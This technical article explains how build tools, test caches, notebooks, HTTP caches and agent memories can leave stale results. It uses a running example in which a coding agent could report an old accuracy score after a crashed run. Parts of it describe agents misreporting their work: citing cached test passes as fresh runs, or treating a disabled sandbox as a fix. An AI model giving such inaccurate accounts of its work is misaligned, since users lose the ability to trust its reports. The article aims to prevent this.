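To check results.json, the tool brings clean.csv up to date and then compares the hashes in the second row. What it does next depends on the edit.

If the agent only adds a comment to preprocess.py, the script gets a new hash, say e7d2. The first row no longer matches, so the tool reruns the cleaning step. The new clean.csv has the same bytes as before and therefore the same hash, 6ab0. The second row still matches, so the tool skips training and the 0.874 is fresh. This is called early cutoff. It works only if the cleaning step writes the same bytes each time, so it would fail if the step put the current date into clean.csv.

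Suppose the agent makes the real edit, which gives preprocess.py the hash b27c. The cleaning step then produces a different file with the hash d93f, so training has to run again, but it crashes. The tool records no new trace for results.json, and the old trace still lists clean.csv as 6ab0, so the result remains out of date. Comparing hashes would also prevent a new run on version B from training on a dataset that version A had cleaned, provided someone had declared clean.csv as an input.

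If the agent undoes the edit, a tool that uses verifying traces has to rerun the cleaning step to get the old clean.csv back, because those traces contain only hashes. A constructive trace also stores the output, so the tool can copy the old clean.csv into place, find that the second row matches, and reuse the 0.874 without running anything.

Bazel uses constructive traces to share build results among a team. If a colleague has already built exactly the same sources, Bazel downloads the finished program. A file with today's date may therefore have been built on another machine last week. An agent can cite the file but should not claim to have built it.

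Some tools shorten the check by recording only the original inputs, here preprocess.py, train.csv and train.py. Mokhov and colleagues call these records deep constructive traces. They rule out early cutoff, so adding a comment would force a full rerun. They can also produce wrong results when a step is nondeterministic, meaning the same inputs can give different outputs.

Mokhov and colleagues give an example with a profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time. The profiler writes its measurements to main.prof, and a second step turns them into a readable report.txt. Someone deletes the local files, and main.prof also disappears from the shared cache. The build tool runs the profiler again and gets slightly different measurements. But the program hasn't changed, so the build tool downloads the old report.txt. The folder now contains new measurements next to a report on the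 old ones, a mixture developers call a Frankenbuild. An agent that quoted report.txt as a summary of main.prof would be attributing the old run's numbers to the new run, even though every hash the build tool checked had matched.

### What Bazel, Snakemake and Nextflow compare

Bazel divides a build into actions, each with declared inputs, named outputs, a command line and environment variables. According to EngFlow's *The Many Caches of Bazel* (2024), Bazel's local cache stores three hashes for each action: one for the command line and other non-file details, one for selected environment variables, and one for the inputs and outputs. Bazel reuses the output only if all three match. For a shared cache, the key also includes the platform, the time limit and the names of the outputs, according to VirtusLab's *How Remote Cache Keys Work*.

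Bazel omits environment variables from the key unless someone has listed them, and it doesn't track tools outside the project's workspace. Its developers give the example of two people with different compilers in /usr/bin, who would wrongly share results because their keys are the same. Similarly, if an agent runs Bazel with the system's copy of Python, a library update might not change the key, in which case Bazel would return a score computed with the old library. Declaring the interpreter and libraries as inputs fixes this.

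Bazel also ignores some changes by design. It can stamp a program with details such as the build time or the current commit. Bazel's *User manual* explains that the tool treats any such value as unchanging unless its name begins with STABLE_, so that the build time alone doesn't force a rebuild every time. If a project stores the commit under a name without that prefix, and the next commit changes only the README, Bazel may reuse a program that displays the previous commit. The program is still valid, but an agent that relied on the stamp would name the wrong version.

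Snakemake is a workflow system that many biologists use. Before version 7.8.0 it relied on modification times alone, like Make. According to I2BC's *Getting started with Snakemake*, a tutorial from a French biology institute, it now has five triggers for rerunning a step:

- `mtime`: an input file is newer than the output
- `input`: the set of input files has changed
- `code`: the step's code has changed
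- `params`: the step's parameters have changed
- `software-env`: the software environment has changed

All five are on by default. `input` concerns which files a step uses, so Snakemake still relies largely on dates to detect new contents in the same file. Some parameters don't count. Snakemake's changelog lists an April 2025 fix that excludes those that a function computes from things like the input or output.

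The `code` trigger has caused both unnecessary warnings and missed reruns. In an issue on Snakemake's GitHub page, a user complained that changing only a script's formatting led to a "code changed" warning. The user could silence it only by going back to using modification times for the whole workflow. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of snakemake* lists a fix that restored reruns after changes to Python rules. Before that fix, Snakemake could leave a result in place after someone had changed the code behind it.

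Nextflow, another workflow system, gives each task a 128-bit hash of its input values, files and command, according to Nextflow's *Execution cache and resume*. When a user restarts a workflow with the `-resume` option, Nextflow looks for an earlier task with the same hash. A new container image, Conda environment (a set of software packages) or script changes the hash, according to Nextflow's *Caching and resuming*. Renaming the process also changes the hash, but this is probably a false alarm because the name rarely affects the result.

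According to Nextflow's *Caching behavior analysis*, the task hash also includes each input file's path, size and modification time by default. Nextflow can therefore miss a change if the new file matches the old one in all three. A "deep" setting makes it hash the file's contents. The same article shows how to list and compare the task hashes of two runs, which an agent could do to find out which steps an edit affected.

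| Tool | What it compares | A change it can miss | A possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make | Modification times of the output and listed inputs | An edit during a run, or a new command | Git rewrites a file with the same contents |
| Bazel | Hashes of declared inputs, the command and listed environment variables | An updated compiler outside the workspace | A listed variable differs but has no effect |
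| Snakemake | Modification times, input set, code, parameters and software environment | New contents in a file with an old date | Someone reformats a script |
| Nextflow | Input values, file details, script, environment and process name | New contents with the same path, size and date | Someone renames a process |

All four can also miss a change to an undeclared input, such as a file that a script opens on its own or a web service's response.

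### Outputs left behind by a failed step

Tools differ in what they do with files after a failure, such as the crash that begins the running example. Make normally leaves them alone. If a command fails halfway through writing its output, the partial file has a recent date, and Make will treat it as complete next time. If the makefile includes the setting .DELETE_ON_ERROR, Make deletes the output when a command fails after starting to change it. The GNU project, which maintains the most common version of Make, describes this as "almost always what you want", but leaves it off by default for compatibility with old makefiles.

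The setting would not have prevented the error in the running example. R2 crashed before it wrote anything, so results.json had not changed and Make would have kept it. Similarly, when a user interrupts Make, it deletes the output only if the file's modification time has changed since Make first checked it, according to GNU.

GNU also recommends writing results to a temporary file and renaming it at the end. This protects against partial files, because results.json changes only when a run finishes. But R1's complete and plausible file then stays in place whenever a later run crashes, while a partial file might have caused an error when the agent tried to read it.

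Snakemake would have prevented the error. It deletes a step's existing output files before rerunning it, and if the step fails, it deletes whatever the step has written. When R2 crashed, there would have been no results.json to open. But this also deletes R1's score, which the agent may need to compare the two versions, unless the agent has saved it elsewhere.

Nextflow keeps both. *Cache and resume*, by Nextflow's developer Seqera, explains that each task has its own directory based on its hash. Version B would have a new hash, so R2 would start in a new directory with no results.json. Nextflow also reuses a task only if all its required outputs exist and its exit code is valid, so it would not treat R2 as finished. The old file can still cause trouble if the workflow copies its results to a shared folder, because that folder would still contain R1's copy after the crash.

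An agent can get most of this protection without a workflow system. The script that starts each run can create a new folder, such as runs/R2, and write every output there. If R2 crashes, runs/R2/results.json doesn't exist, and R1's score is still in runs/R1. This takes a few lines of code and no hashing, but it only prevents confusion about which run wrote a file. If the agent edits the code after a successful run, the score in that run's folder is stale for the new version.

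### Cached test results

Tests are the evidence that coding agents cite most directly, and some test tools reuse old passes automatically. By default, Bazel reruns a test only if the test or something it depends on has changed, its last run failed, someone has marked it as "external", or the user has asked for several runs. Otherwise it returns the stored pass.

Bazel's output for a cached test looks much like that of a real run. According to VirtusLab's *Test Caching*, Bazel prints "(cached)" beside the test and a summary such as "Executed 0 out of 1 tests: 1 test passes", and it displays the original run's running time. An agent that looks only for the word "passes" or a plausible running time could easily conclude that the test has just run.

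The command-line tool for the Go programming language works similarly. It reuses a passing test result if the compiled test program is identical and the command contains only certain options. According to Go's documentation, the tool prints "(cached)" in place of the running time, which makes a cached pass easier to recognise than in Bazel. When an edit to a library function leaves the test program identical, Go relinks the program but doesn't rerun the test, which is another form of early cutoff.

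The first version of Go's cache did not check the environment variables and data files that a test reads. In the original description of the change, Russ Cox, one of Go's lead developers, expected users to bypass the cache when these mattered. Go later added both to the check, but included only files within the package's own source tree. The option `-count=1`, which Cox explained as a request to "run this 1 time, not 0", forces a new execution.

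A cached pass can be fresh evidence, but it isn't a second observation. This matters most for flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. A test that fails 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing once, but only about a 17% chance of passing five times in a row (0.7⁵), so five real passes are much stronger evidence of reliability than one. If the tool ran the test once and displayed the stored result four more times, the agent still has only one observation.

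Bazel's default also favours passes, because it reruns a failed test but keeps a successful result. If an agent repeats the command after each failure, the test with a 30% failure rate has a 97% chance of passing within three attempts. Bazel then stores that pass and returns it until an input changes. *Debugging flaky tests with Bazel* (Chodorow, 2015) shows a flaky test that passed and then failed when rerun without the cache. If a test is marked as flaky, Bazel automatically runs it up to three times. If it fails and later passes, Bazel labels it "FLAKY" but treats it as a pass when setting the exit code.

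MongoDB, a database company, turned off Bazel's cached test results by default because most of its tests were somewhat nondeterministic, as Moody explains in *disable bazel test caching by default*. skills.sh's *Bazel Test Hygiene* (2026) also tells coding agents always to disable cached results, on the grounds that Bazel can otherwise run an old test program after an edit.

The advice is reasonable for flaky tests, but it doesn't really solve the problem it describes. The option controls only whether Bazel reuses the test result. If Bazel has not detected an edit and has kept an old test program, the option makes it run that old program again, and the new result would still be stale. The better remedy is to find the input that Bazel is missing.

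*Bazel Test Hygiene* also describes a filter option that reports "PASSED" when no test matches the filter. The tool does run, but it tests nothing, so an agent should check how many tests ran as well as whether they passed.

Bazel's `--check_tests_up_to_date` option checks whether stored test results still apply, without running any tests. If the source code or build options have changed, Bazel prints "test result is not up-to-date" and returns a non-zero exit code. An agent could run this check just before writing its report. The check is only as reliable as the declared inputs, though. According to Bazel's *Test encyclopedia*, a test's outcome must depend only on declared inputs and other resources that stay constant, but Bazel does not currently enforce this.

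When an agent reports test results, it should name the version they apply to and state how many tests ran just now. For example:

| What happened | What the agent can report |
|---|---|
| All five results came from the cache | "All 5 tests pass for commit 4e1c. None ran just now, because the recorded inputs of their earlier passes haven't changed." |
| Two tests ran and three came from the cache | "All 5 tests pass for commit 4e1c. I ran 2 and reused 3 earlier passes." |
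| The user asked for a new run | "I ran all 5 tests again on commit 4e1c with caching off, and they passed." |
| The agent fixed a flaky test | "The test passed in 50 out of 50 new runs on commit 4e1c." |

The number of runs is especially useful in the last case because it lets the user judge whether the test was run enough times. For example, a test that still failed 6% of the time would pass 50 runs in a row about once in 22 tries.

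### Choosing which old results to rerun

Build tools usually rerun everything that is out of date, which works well when a step takes seconds. But a scientific analysis may take days and depend on outside data that changes every month. ReComp, a project at Newcastle University, studied which results to rerun in such cases. The project's paper *Preserving the value of large scale data analytics over time* (Missier, Cała and Rathi, 2016) describes how results lose value as the input data drifts, the algorithms improve, and the reference datasets change.

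Rerunning every analysis after a database update can be wasteful, as in genetics, a case study in *Selective and recurring re-computation of Big Data analytics tasks* (Cala and Missier, 2017). Suppose a laboratory has compared the genomes of 1,000 patients with a database of disease-causing gene variants, and the database then receives an update with 40 changed entries. The update changes the hash of the whole database, so the rule from the build tools marks all 1,000 results as stale. But if only 12 patients have variants that appear in the changed entries, the laboratory may need to rerun only those 12 analyses. It has to compare new entries with every patient's variants, because a new entry could matter to a patient whose earlier analysis found nothing.

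ReComp also asks what to do when there isn't enough money or computing time for every rerun that might matter. The aim is to choose the reruns with the highest expected return for the available budget. One simple way to write this is:

```
choose the set S of old results that maximises   Σ pᵢ vᵢ
while keeping                                    Σ cᵢ ≤ B
```

Here pᵢ is the chance that result i has changed in a way that matters, vᵢ is the value of finding that out, B is the budget, and cᵢ is the part of the budget that rerunning result i would use. Both sums run over the results in S.

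Suppose a library update has made three of an agent's results stale, and the agent has four hours of computing time. The numbers are invented:

| Result | Chance of a meaningful change | Value of finding out | Hours to rerun | Expected value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the data format | 5% | 4 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Main accuracy score | 20% | 10 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Comparison with an older model | 20% | 3 | 8 | 0.08 |

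The agent should rerun the format check and the main score, which together take 3.1 hours. Rerunning the comparison with the older model doesn't fit the budget. Its result may well be unchanged, but nobody has confirmed this, so the agent should report it along with the old library version.

The probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. A laboratory that receives the same kind of database update every month can learn from past updates how often they change its results, but a coding agent that has just rewritten a function usually has no comparable history. ReComp's later work is also narrower than its original description of the problem. *Efficient re-computation of big data analytics processes* considers full and partial reruns, but only after changes to reference datasets and original inputs, not after changes to libraries and the computing environment, which are common reasons for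 an agent's results to go stale. For those changes, the agent has to make a rough estimate or rerun the work when that takes little time or compute.

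## Finding the inputs that nobody declared

All these rules compare the recorded inputs with their current versions. If an input is missing from the record, the tool can't compare it, and the result stays marked as fresh however much that input changes.

Suppose preprocess.py also depends on two inputs that nobody declared. A lookup table, /srv/shared/categories.csv, sorts product codes into categories, and an environment variable, DROP_RARE, controls whether the script removes rare categories. After R2 crashes, the agent undoes its edit, so the code is version A again. Meanwhile, a colleague has corrected 300 rows of the lookup table.

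The agent now requests the current code's accuracy from a build tool. The tool hashes preprocess.py, train.py and train.csv, finds that all three match R1's record, and returns the recorded accuracy, 0.874. A new run would read the corrected table and might score 0.861. A better hash function wouldn't help, because the tool doesn't hash the table, and neither would a PROV record, because it doesn't list the table.

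*OxyMake* (2026), which describes a workflow engine that compares hashes, calls this a false cache hit. It lists common causes, including helper scripts, configuration files, language settings and programs that a command finds through the system's search path. According to the paper, a false cache hit is more dangerous than an unnecessary rerun because it is silent.

A forced rerun would use the corrected table, but it wouldn't help with an undeclared leftover, such as a dataset that version A had cleaned.

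Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, tested the effect of one missing input by using Make to run a small workflow in which one step approves a research result under the current policy. In four test cases, the policy file was edited. When the makefile listed that file, Make brought everything up to date in all four cases. When the makefile left it out, Make failed to do so in all four, although the step still read the file. The researchers designed these cases to trigger the fault, so they don't show how common it is.

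### How often build scripts miss an input

Missing inputs are common even in popular, well-maintained projects. Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds*, checked 612 projects that used either Make or Gradle, a build tool popular for Java and Android programs. Their tool, BuildFS, works in three steps:

1. It adds a few lines to the build so that each step prints its declared inputs and announces when it starts and ends.
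2. It runs one full build under strace, a Linux program that logs system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The log shows every file that each step opened.
3. It reports any file that a step read without declaring it.

| | Gradle | Make |
|---|---|---|
| Projects checked | 312 | 300 |
| Projects with a missing input | 58 (19%) | 249 (83%) |
| Faults of this kind | 122 missing inputs | 15,740 rules with missing inputs |

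To confirm a fault, the researchers changed the undeclared file and checked that the build tool failed to rerun the step. They also sent fixes to 71 projects. Developers in 45 of them accepted fixes for 235 faults, including some steps in the wrong order and some undeclared outputs.

Most of the Make faults involved header files, which hold definitions that several source files share. In one project, cqmetrics, the developers followed the recommended practice of having the compiler list the headers. But the makefile loaded those lists for only two of the three compiled files, so changing a header could leave old code in the finished program.

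The case of kscript, a Gradle project, is closer to the evidence that agents cite. Its tests read a folder of sample files, but the test step did not declare that folder as an input. If someone changed the samples, Gradle would still treat the earlier pass as current.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose popular projects and could analyse only those that built without manual help, so the sample was not random. An agent's quickly written scripts probably declare fewer of their inputs, if any.

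An earlier tool, mkcheck, tests a makefile by marking each source file as changed, one at a time, and checking which outputs Make rebuilds. This can take hours or days for a project with a hundred files. It also treats everything a process reads as an input to everything that process writes. That works for Make, which usually starts a new process for each step. But Gradle runs many steps in one process, so unrelated steps would appear to depend on each other.

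A single check also goes out of date, because an edit can add a new input. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) presents EChecker, a tool that monitors the partial rebuilds after each commit. It also looks for redundant dependencies, which cause false alarms because they are declared inputs that a step never uses.

### Blocking undeclared reads

One remedy is to make the run hermetic, so that it can read only its declared inputs. If someone forgets to declare a file, the run fails immediately, and a person or agent can then declare it.

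Bazel does this with a sandbox. On Linux, its strongest version works as follows:

1. Bazel creates a temporary directory containing links to the step's declared inputs.
2. It runs the command in that directory. The rest of the file system is read-only, and the command cannot see other processes.
3. When the command finishes, Bazel moves the expected outputs into the workspace and deletes the temporary directory.

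VirtusLab's *Hermeticity & Sandboxing* gives the example of a command that reads an undeclared file, config/input.txt. The command fails in the sandbox because the file isn't in the temporary directory. Turning off the sandbox makes the error disappear, which shows that the command depends on something outside its declared inputs, but an agent could easily mistake this for a fix.

The sandbox would also keep R2 from loading a cleaned dataset that version A had left in the project folder, as long as the script used a relative path. It would not catch the lookup table, though, because preprocess.py opens /srv/shared/categories.csv by its full path. According to Bazel's documentation, sandboxing "doesn't hide the host environment in any way", and a command can still read any file whose full path it knows. The documentation describes other gaps too:

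- **Network access.** Bazel can block it, but this is optional.
- **Persistent workers.** These are helper processes that keep running between steps to save time. Their sandboxing is weaker.
- **Silent fallback.** The Linux sandbox often can't start inside a Docker container, which is where many coding agents work. Bazel then switches to a simpler sandbox, or to none if no sandbox works, without stopping the build. Requesting the Linux sandbox by name makes Bazel stop with an error instead.

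Nix, a package manager, isolates its builds more strictly. *OxyMake* notes that the sandboxes of Nix and Guix, a similar tool, make undeclared reads fail at build time. A Nix build normally has access only to the packages it declares, so it couldn't read the lookup table even with the full path. The drawback is that Nix works with whole packages. According to *Nix* (2026), a critical review, a change to any part of a package's source code makes Nix rebuild the entire package. The review also mentions a compiler that puts a new unique ID into its output each time, so two isolated builds of the same source can still differ.

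OxyMake has no sandbox, because it has to run users' existing code on machines where isolation may be unavailable. Users have to declare their scripts and tools and pin the versions of their libraries. OxyMake writes the declared inputs to a file that people can inspect, but they have to notice any missing inputs themselves.

Hermetic runs also make more results reusable. VirtusLab's *Hermeticity* describes integration tests at Canva, a design software company, that shared one set of storage containers. Bazel could not track the state of those containers, so the tests ran in full on every build, which could easily take over 50 minutes. Once each test started its own containers inside the sandbox, Bazel could cache the results.

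### Recording what a run actually read

The other remedy is to let the run read whatever it likes and record what it opened. Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt (2020), in *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies*, built a tool called Rattle that needs only a list of commands, with no declared inputs:

1. Rattle runs a command while a tracer logs the files that the command reads and writes.
2. When the command finishes, Rattle hashes those files and stores the hashes with the command.
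3. Before running the same command again, it hashes the files again. If nothing has changed, it skips the command.

A trace of R1 would include /srv/shared/categories.csv, so the colleague's correction would make the 0.874 stale. It would also include the Python interpreter and the libraries that R1 loaded. *LaForge* (2021) describes a similar tool, since renamed Riker. It also traces the commands that each command starts, so it can rerun only the affected parts of a build even when the user writes the whole build as one command.

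Researchers also use tracing outside software builds. ReproZip, one of the tools that Liu and colleagues review, records a program's dependencies as it runs so that others can repeat the run. Tracing probably suits an agent's exploratory work better than a sandbox does, because an agent that has just written a script often can't list everything the script's libraries will open.

Tracing can also miss inputs. On Linux, Rattle's tracer replaces a standard system library with a version that logs file accesses. It misses file accesses by programs that don't use that library, including many written in Go. A tracer that observes system calls directly, as strace does, avoids this problem. On a Mac, security rules prevent Rattle's tracer from tracing system programs such as the built-in compiler.

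A file may also change during the run. Rattle, like Bazel, can then store a result with the wrong hash. Spall and colleagues point out that a tool can detect the change by checking whether the file's modification time is later than the command's start time.

A log of file accesses will not show DROP_RARE either, because a program receives its environment variables in memory when it starts and doesn't open a file to look one up. The script that launches the run can save all the variables, but those that change every run, such as a session ID, would cause false alarms unless the script filters them out.

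Neither remedy fully covers inputs that aren't files:

| Input | In a sandbox | In a file trace | What the launching script can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Needs separate control | Missing | Save or fix the relevant variables |
| Current time | The program can usually still read it | Missing | Pass the time as an argument |
| Random numbers | The program can still generate them | Missing | Pass and record a seed |
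| Remote service | Blocked only if the network is off | Missing | Save the request and response |
| Processor or GPU | Usually visible to the program | Missing | Record the hardware model |

Spall and colleagues recommend a similar approach for times, random values and processor features. A small script runs every time, looks up the value and passes it to the main command. The value is then part of the command, so the tool can detect when it changes.

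### Variables that outlive their code

Sandboxes and file traces work best when each run starts a new process. Many agents instead work in a session that stays open, such as a command shell or a Jupyter notebook, whose separate cells of code can be run in any order. Variables remain in memory after the code that created them has changed.

Suppose the agent imports preprocess.py into a Python session, edits the file and then calls its cleaning function again. Python normally loads a file only once per session, so the call still runs version A, even if the agent repeats the import. The run is new, and the file on disk has version B's hash, but the score comes from version A. A file trace of the second call would show no read of preprocess.py, because Python read the file before the edit.

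*I-PTC* (2026), which gives agents a persistent Python session, argues that hidden state is less of a problem for agents than for people. Its reason is that an agent's history lists every cell, output and error in order, so the agent can work out what is in memory. This is true in principle, but the agent still has to notice that an import from forty steps ago matters. An agent could make the results.json mistake even with everything needed to avoid it in its history.

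A crash makes the session harder to interpret. In I-PTC, changes that a cell made before failing stay in memory, so the agent can continue without repeating the work. But *CRANE-LLM* (2026), a study of crashes in machine-learning notebooks, shows that a failing cell can leave a model's parameters partly updated and Jupyter has no built-in way to undo this. If R2 crashed halfway through training in such a session, the agent could still measure the accuracy of the half-trained model and report it as version B's.

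Macke, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions*, built a tool called NBSafety that warns users about stale variables. It gives each variable a timestamp, which is the number of the cell execution that last changed it, and records the other variables that went into it, its parents. The rule is:

```
A variable s is stale if it has a parent p such that
    timestamp(p) > timestamp(s), or
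    p is itself stale
```

For example, cell 1 sets min_count to 5, cell 2 uses it to create clean_data, and cell 3 trains on clean_data and prints the accuracy. The agent runs all three, changes min_count to 10, and reruns cell 1 as execution 4. If it then reruns cell 3 without rerunning cell 2, it will print a new accuracy based on data cleaned with the old min_count. NBSafety would mark clean_data as stale, because its timestamp is 2 and its parent's is 4, and would suggest running cell 2 first. This check is much like Make's rule applied to variables in memory, and it can cause similar false alarms when a cell reruns and produces the same value.

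Macke and colleagues replayed 666 real notebook sessions from GitHub and found potential errors of this kind in 117 (about 18%). In the other sessions, users were more than seven times as likely to rerun a cell that NBSafety would have suggested as they were to rerun a random cell, even though they weren't using the tool. This suggests that people often, but not always, recognise which cells need rerunning.

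Reactive notebooks go further and rerun the affected cells automatically. *When Do Reactive Notebooks Fail to React?* (Lu, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them, Marimo, Observable and IPyflow, using edits to real notebooks and small artificial ones. All three handled simple assignments such as `x = 5`. They had trouble with code that changes part of an existing object, such as deleting rows from a table. Marimo and Observable don't support this when another cell created the object, but they didn't warn the user. IPyflow handled 34 of the 45 artificial cases of this type that it was meant to support.

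None of the three tracks changes to files. IPyflow also reran 2.8 times as many cells as necessary on the real notebooks. In one case, a small edit to a learning rate caused over 1,500 seconds of unnecessary work. Clearing the memory, deleting every file the notebook had created and rerunning everything from the top worked in all the tests. For an agent, deleting the files is as important as clearing the memory, because it removes any leftover results.json.

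*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It blocks any cell that changes something an earlier cell has read, or that reads and overwrites the same variable. In one of the paper's examples, a cell multiplies sensor readings by 1.8 to calibrate them. When the scientist changes the factor to 1.85 and reruns the cell, it multiplies the already calibrated readings, leaving them at 3.33 times the raw values instead of 1.85 times. Rerunning the plot doesn't help, because the data in memory is wrong. FlowBook stops the cell the first time it runs and prompts the scientist to save the calibrated readings under a new name.

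The researchers proved that if FlowBook marks no cell as stale, the visible outputs match what some top-to-bottom run could produce. They tested it on 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and it flagged 203 cells in 48 of them. For 126 of these cells, a visible output changed when the researchers reran either the cell and those below it or an earlier cell whose data it had overwritten. Only 11 were false alarms. The notebooks had just run from top to bottom and were still correct, so the numbers measure how easily a rerun could break them. An AI agent repaired all 203 cells with small edits.

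FlowBook also records which files each cell opens and can undo a blocked cell's changes to them. But its rules cover changes that cells make, so it would probably miss a colleague's edit to the lookup table. *Plainbook* (2026) describes a notebook that always runs from top to bottom and saves the variables after each cell to avoid repeating work. The notebook can't track state outside Python's variables, such as open files.

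The simplest precaution is for an agent to explore in a persistent session but compute any number it plans to report in a new process, with a new output folder. The new process starts without the old variables and imports, but it inherits the environment variables of the shell that starts it, so the agent should reset those too. If DROP_RARE is still set from an earlier experiment, the new run will use it.

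### Web pages and other people's services

An agent can copy a lookup table into its project and record its hash, but it can't stop a shop from changing a price or a company from updating its model. HTTP, the web's protocol, has rules for when a stored copy of a web page is still usable, which also use the words "fresh" and "stale" but with different meanings.

Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, in *HTTP Caching*, define a response as fresh if its age is less than its freshness lifetime:

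```
response_is_fresh = (freshness_lifetime > current_age)
```

The server usually sets the lifetime in advance, so it is only a prediction. If the server sends `max-age=3600`, caches may reuse the page for an hour without checking for changes. If the price changes after five minutes, the stored page is still fresh under HTTP's definition for another 55 minutes, but it is stale evidence of the current price. A page may also be unchanged after its lifetime ends.

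If the server gives no lifetime for a page, a cache may estimate one from the date the page last changed. A typical setting is 10% of the time since that date, so a cache could reuse a page for ten days if it last changed 100 days ago. This is reasonable for saving network traffic, but the reused page is weak evidence for a claim about today.

A page may already be old when an agent downloads it. Suppose a network cache requests a page, receives it two seconds later with an `Age` of 600 seconds, and keeps it for 300 seconds before the agent asks for it. The agent then receives a page that is about 902 seconds old. The `Age` field shows this, but a missing `Age` field doesn't prove that the page came directly from the original server.

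To find out whether a page has changed, an agent can use a validator, which is a label for a particular version of the page. The most useful one is the ETag:

1. The agent downloads the page and saves it with its ETag, for example "v17".
2. Before writing its report, the agent asks for the page again and includes "v17" in a field called `If-None-Match`.
3. If the label still matches, the server replies "304 Not Modified" and doesn't resend the page. If the page has changed, the server sends the new version.

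A cache between the agent and the server may answer this request itself. The agent can add `Cache-Control: no-cache` to ask the cache to check with the original server, but the cache may ignore this. If the server returns an error, the cache may sometimes send its old copy. An agent should look at the reply's status and age before it claims to have checked the live page.

The server also determines what counts as a new version. If it changes the ETag whenever an advertisement changes, comparing ETags will produce false alarms. If the ETag doesn't cover everything on the page, the agent can miss a change. Some pages have no validator, so the agent has to download them again and compare the relevant passage with its saved copy.

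Saving the page with its address and the time makes a narrower claim possible: "The shop listed the product at $40 at 14:05 on 5 December." Developers often do something similar with an API, the interface through which one program uses another's service, by saving a response and running their tests against it. The test no longer depends on the network, and a pass is good evidence that the code handles that response, though it doesn't show that the code works with the service today.

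A hosted AI model is harder to check than a page. The agent can save its prompts and the model's answers, but usually not the model itself. The model's name may stay the same after an update, so often the only way to detect a change is to test the model again.

### Auditing sources that send no notice

When nobody announces changes, an agent can check its sources at intervals that depend on how quickly they change. If a page changes at random about once every 30 days and the agent checks it weekly, the chance that it has changed since the last check rises to about 21% by the end of the week and averages about 11%. Checking just before each report is better if it takes only one request.

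An agent can tell whether a price has changed by checking it once. A hosted model takes more checks, because even an unchanged model makes some mistakes. Suppose a model that grades the classifier's answers is wrong on 5% of questions with known answers, and an unannounced update raises this to 25%. A single wrong grade is only weak evidence of the update, so the agent needs a rule for combining many results.

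One simple rule adds 1 to a score for each mistake, subtracts 1 for each correct grade, never lets the score fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches some limit. After the update, the model is five times as likely to be wrong, but the score still changes by an average of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per question, so it tends to move away from the alarm.

A likelihood ratio gives each result a weight based on how much more probable it is after the change than before:

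```
mistake:        ln(0.25 / 0.05) =  1.61
correct grade:  ln(0.75 / 0.95) = −0.24
```

A mistake should therefore count about seven times as much as a correct grade. If each mistake adds 7 to the score and each correct grade subtracts 1, the score changes by an average of −0.6 per question before the update and +1.0 after it. So the score stays low while the model is unchanged and climbs once the model gets worse.

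Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, compared such rules on agents' memories. These are stored answers that save an agent from repeating several steps of reasoning. The researchers edited facts in a knowledge base so that some memories became wrong, and checked a random 10% of queries against the correct answers. They tested two simple counters, modelled on the existing memory systems ExpeL and ACE, and a likelihood-ratio rule on the same 156 stale memories:

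| | ExpeL-style counter | ACE-style counter | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale memories still in use at the end | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| Average uses before removal, counting at most 10,000 | 4,069 | 3,949 | 67 |

The likelihood-ratio rule removed stale memories about 60 times sooner. Most of these memories were wrong at least three-quarters of the time after the edit, so the counters moved in the right direction. But they had no limit on how much credit a memory could build up, so one that had been right hundreds of times before the edit could be wrong for a long time before its failures outweighed its successes.

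The advantage was smaller for real changes. On a record of Wikidata facts from 1992 to 2016, where typically about 3% of a memory's answers changed each year, the counters left 84% of stale memories in use, compared with 37% for the likelihood ratio. The experiments also relied on an exact check of each answer, which an agent often doesn't have.

Audits are also useful when a source does announce its changes, because some notices may not arrive. Zhou and colleagues compared removing memories only when a notice arrived with a system that also tested new memories before trusting them and used likelihood-ratio audits. The table shows the number of stale answers per 10,000 queries:

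| Share of changes announced | Notices only | Notices, tests and audits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

Audits work best for sources that an agent uses often, because a rarely used source can change again before the agent has collected enough results to judge it. The agent can check a rarely used source again when it writes the report, or give the date of its last check.

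## Telling the agent what is stale, and whether it listens

A tool that marks results.json as out of date prevents a false report only if the agent reads the mark and acts on it. Agents keep earlier results in their context (the model's current input text) and in notes for later sessions, and neither changes when the code does. After R2 crashes, the agent's context still contains the line in which R1 printed 0.874, and its notes may still list the accuracy as checked.

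### Anchors below file level

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a memory for claims that a coding agent has verified. Ordinary notes show that an agent checked something and where, but not the exact content it checked against. EA-Graph stores each claim with anchors, which link it to hashes of that content. To test whether the claim still holds, a program hashes the content again.

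Build tools usually compare hashes of whole files. An EA-Graph anchor can point to something smaller, such as one entry in a table, one setting in a configuration file or one column in a database. The anchor identifies the item by the kind of store, the path of the container and the item's position inside it.

Hsu and colleagues use a price table as their example. In simplified form, the file could look like this:

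```
# rates.py
RATE_TABLE  = {"base": 0.10, "vip": 0.80}

BASE_RATE   = RATE_TABLE["base"]
ACTIVE_RATE = RATE_TABLE["vip"]
```

1. An agent verifies two behaviours, `price_for("base")` and `price_for("vip")`. The pricing code refers to the rates as BASE_RATE and ACTIVE_RATE.
2. EA-Graph follows each of these names to the table entry that defines it. This is alias resolution. An anchor on the ACTIVE_RATE line alone would miss a new price, because that line stays the same when the number in the table changes.
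3. EA-Graph stores a hash of 0.10 with the base claim and a hash of 0.80 with the vip claim.
4. A new version of the table arrives. The base entry is the same. The vip entry has changed, but the supplier has left out its new value.
5. EA-Graph checks the anchors again. The base claim is still fresh. The vip claim is stale, and nobody can settle it without the missing value.

A hash of the whole file would have withdrawn both claims. A changed value like this is also easy to miss without a check. Deleting a file or renaming a function usually causes an error, but a project with a different number in a table still compiles and runs.

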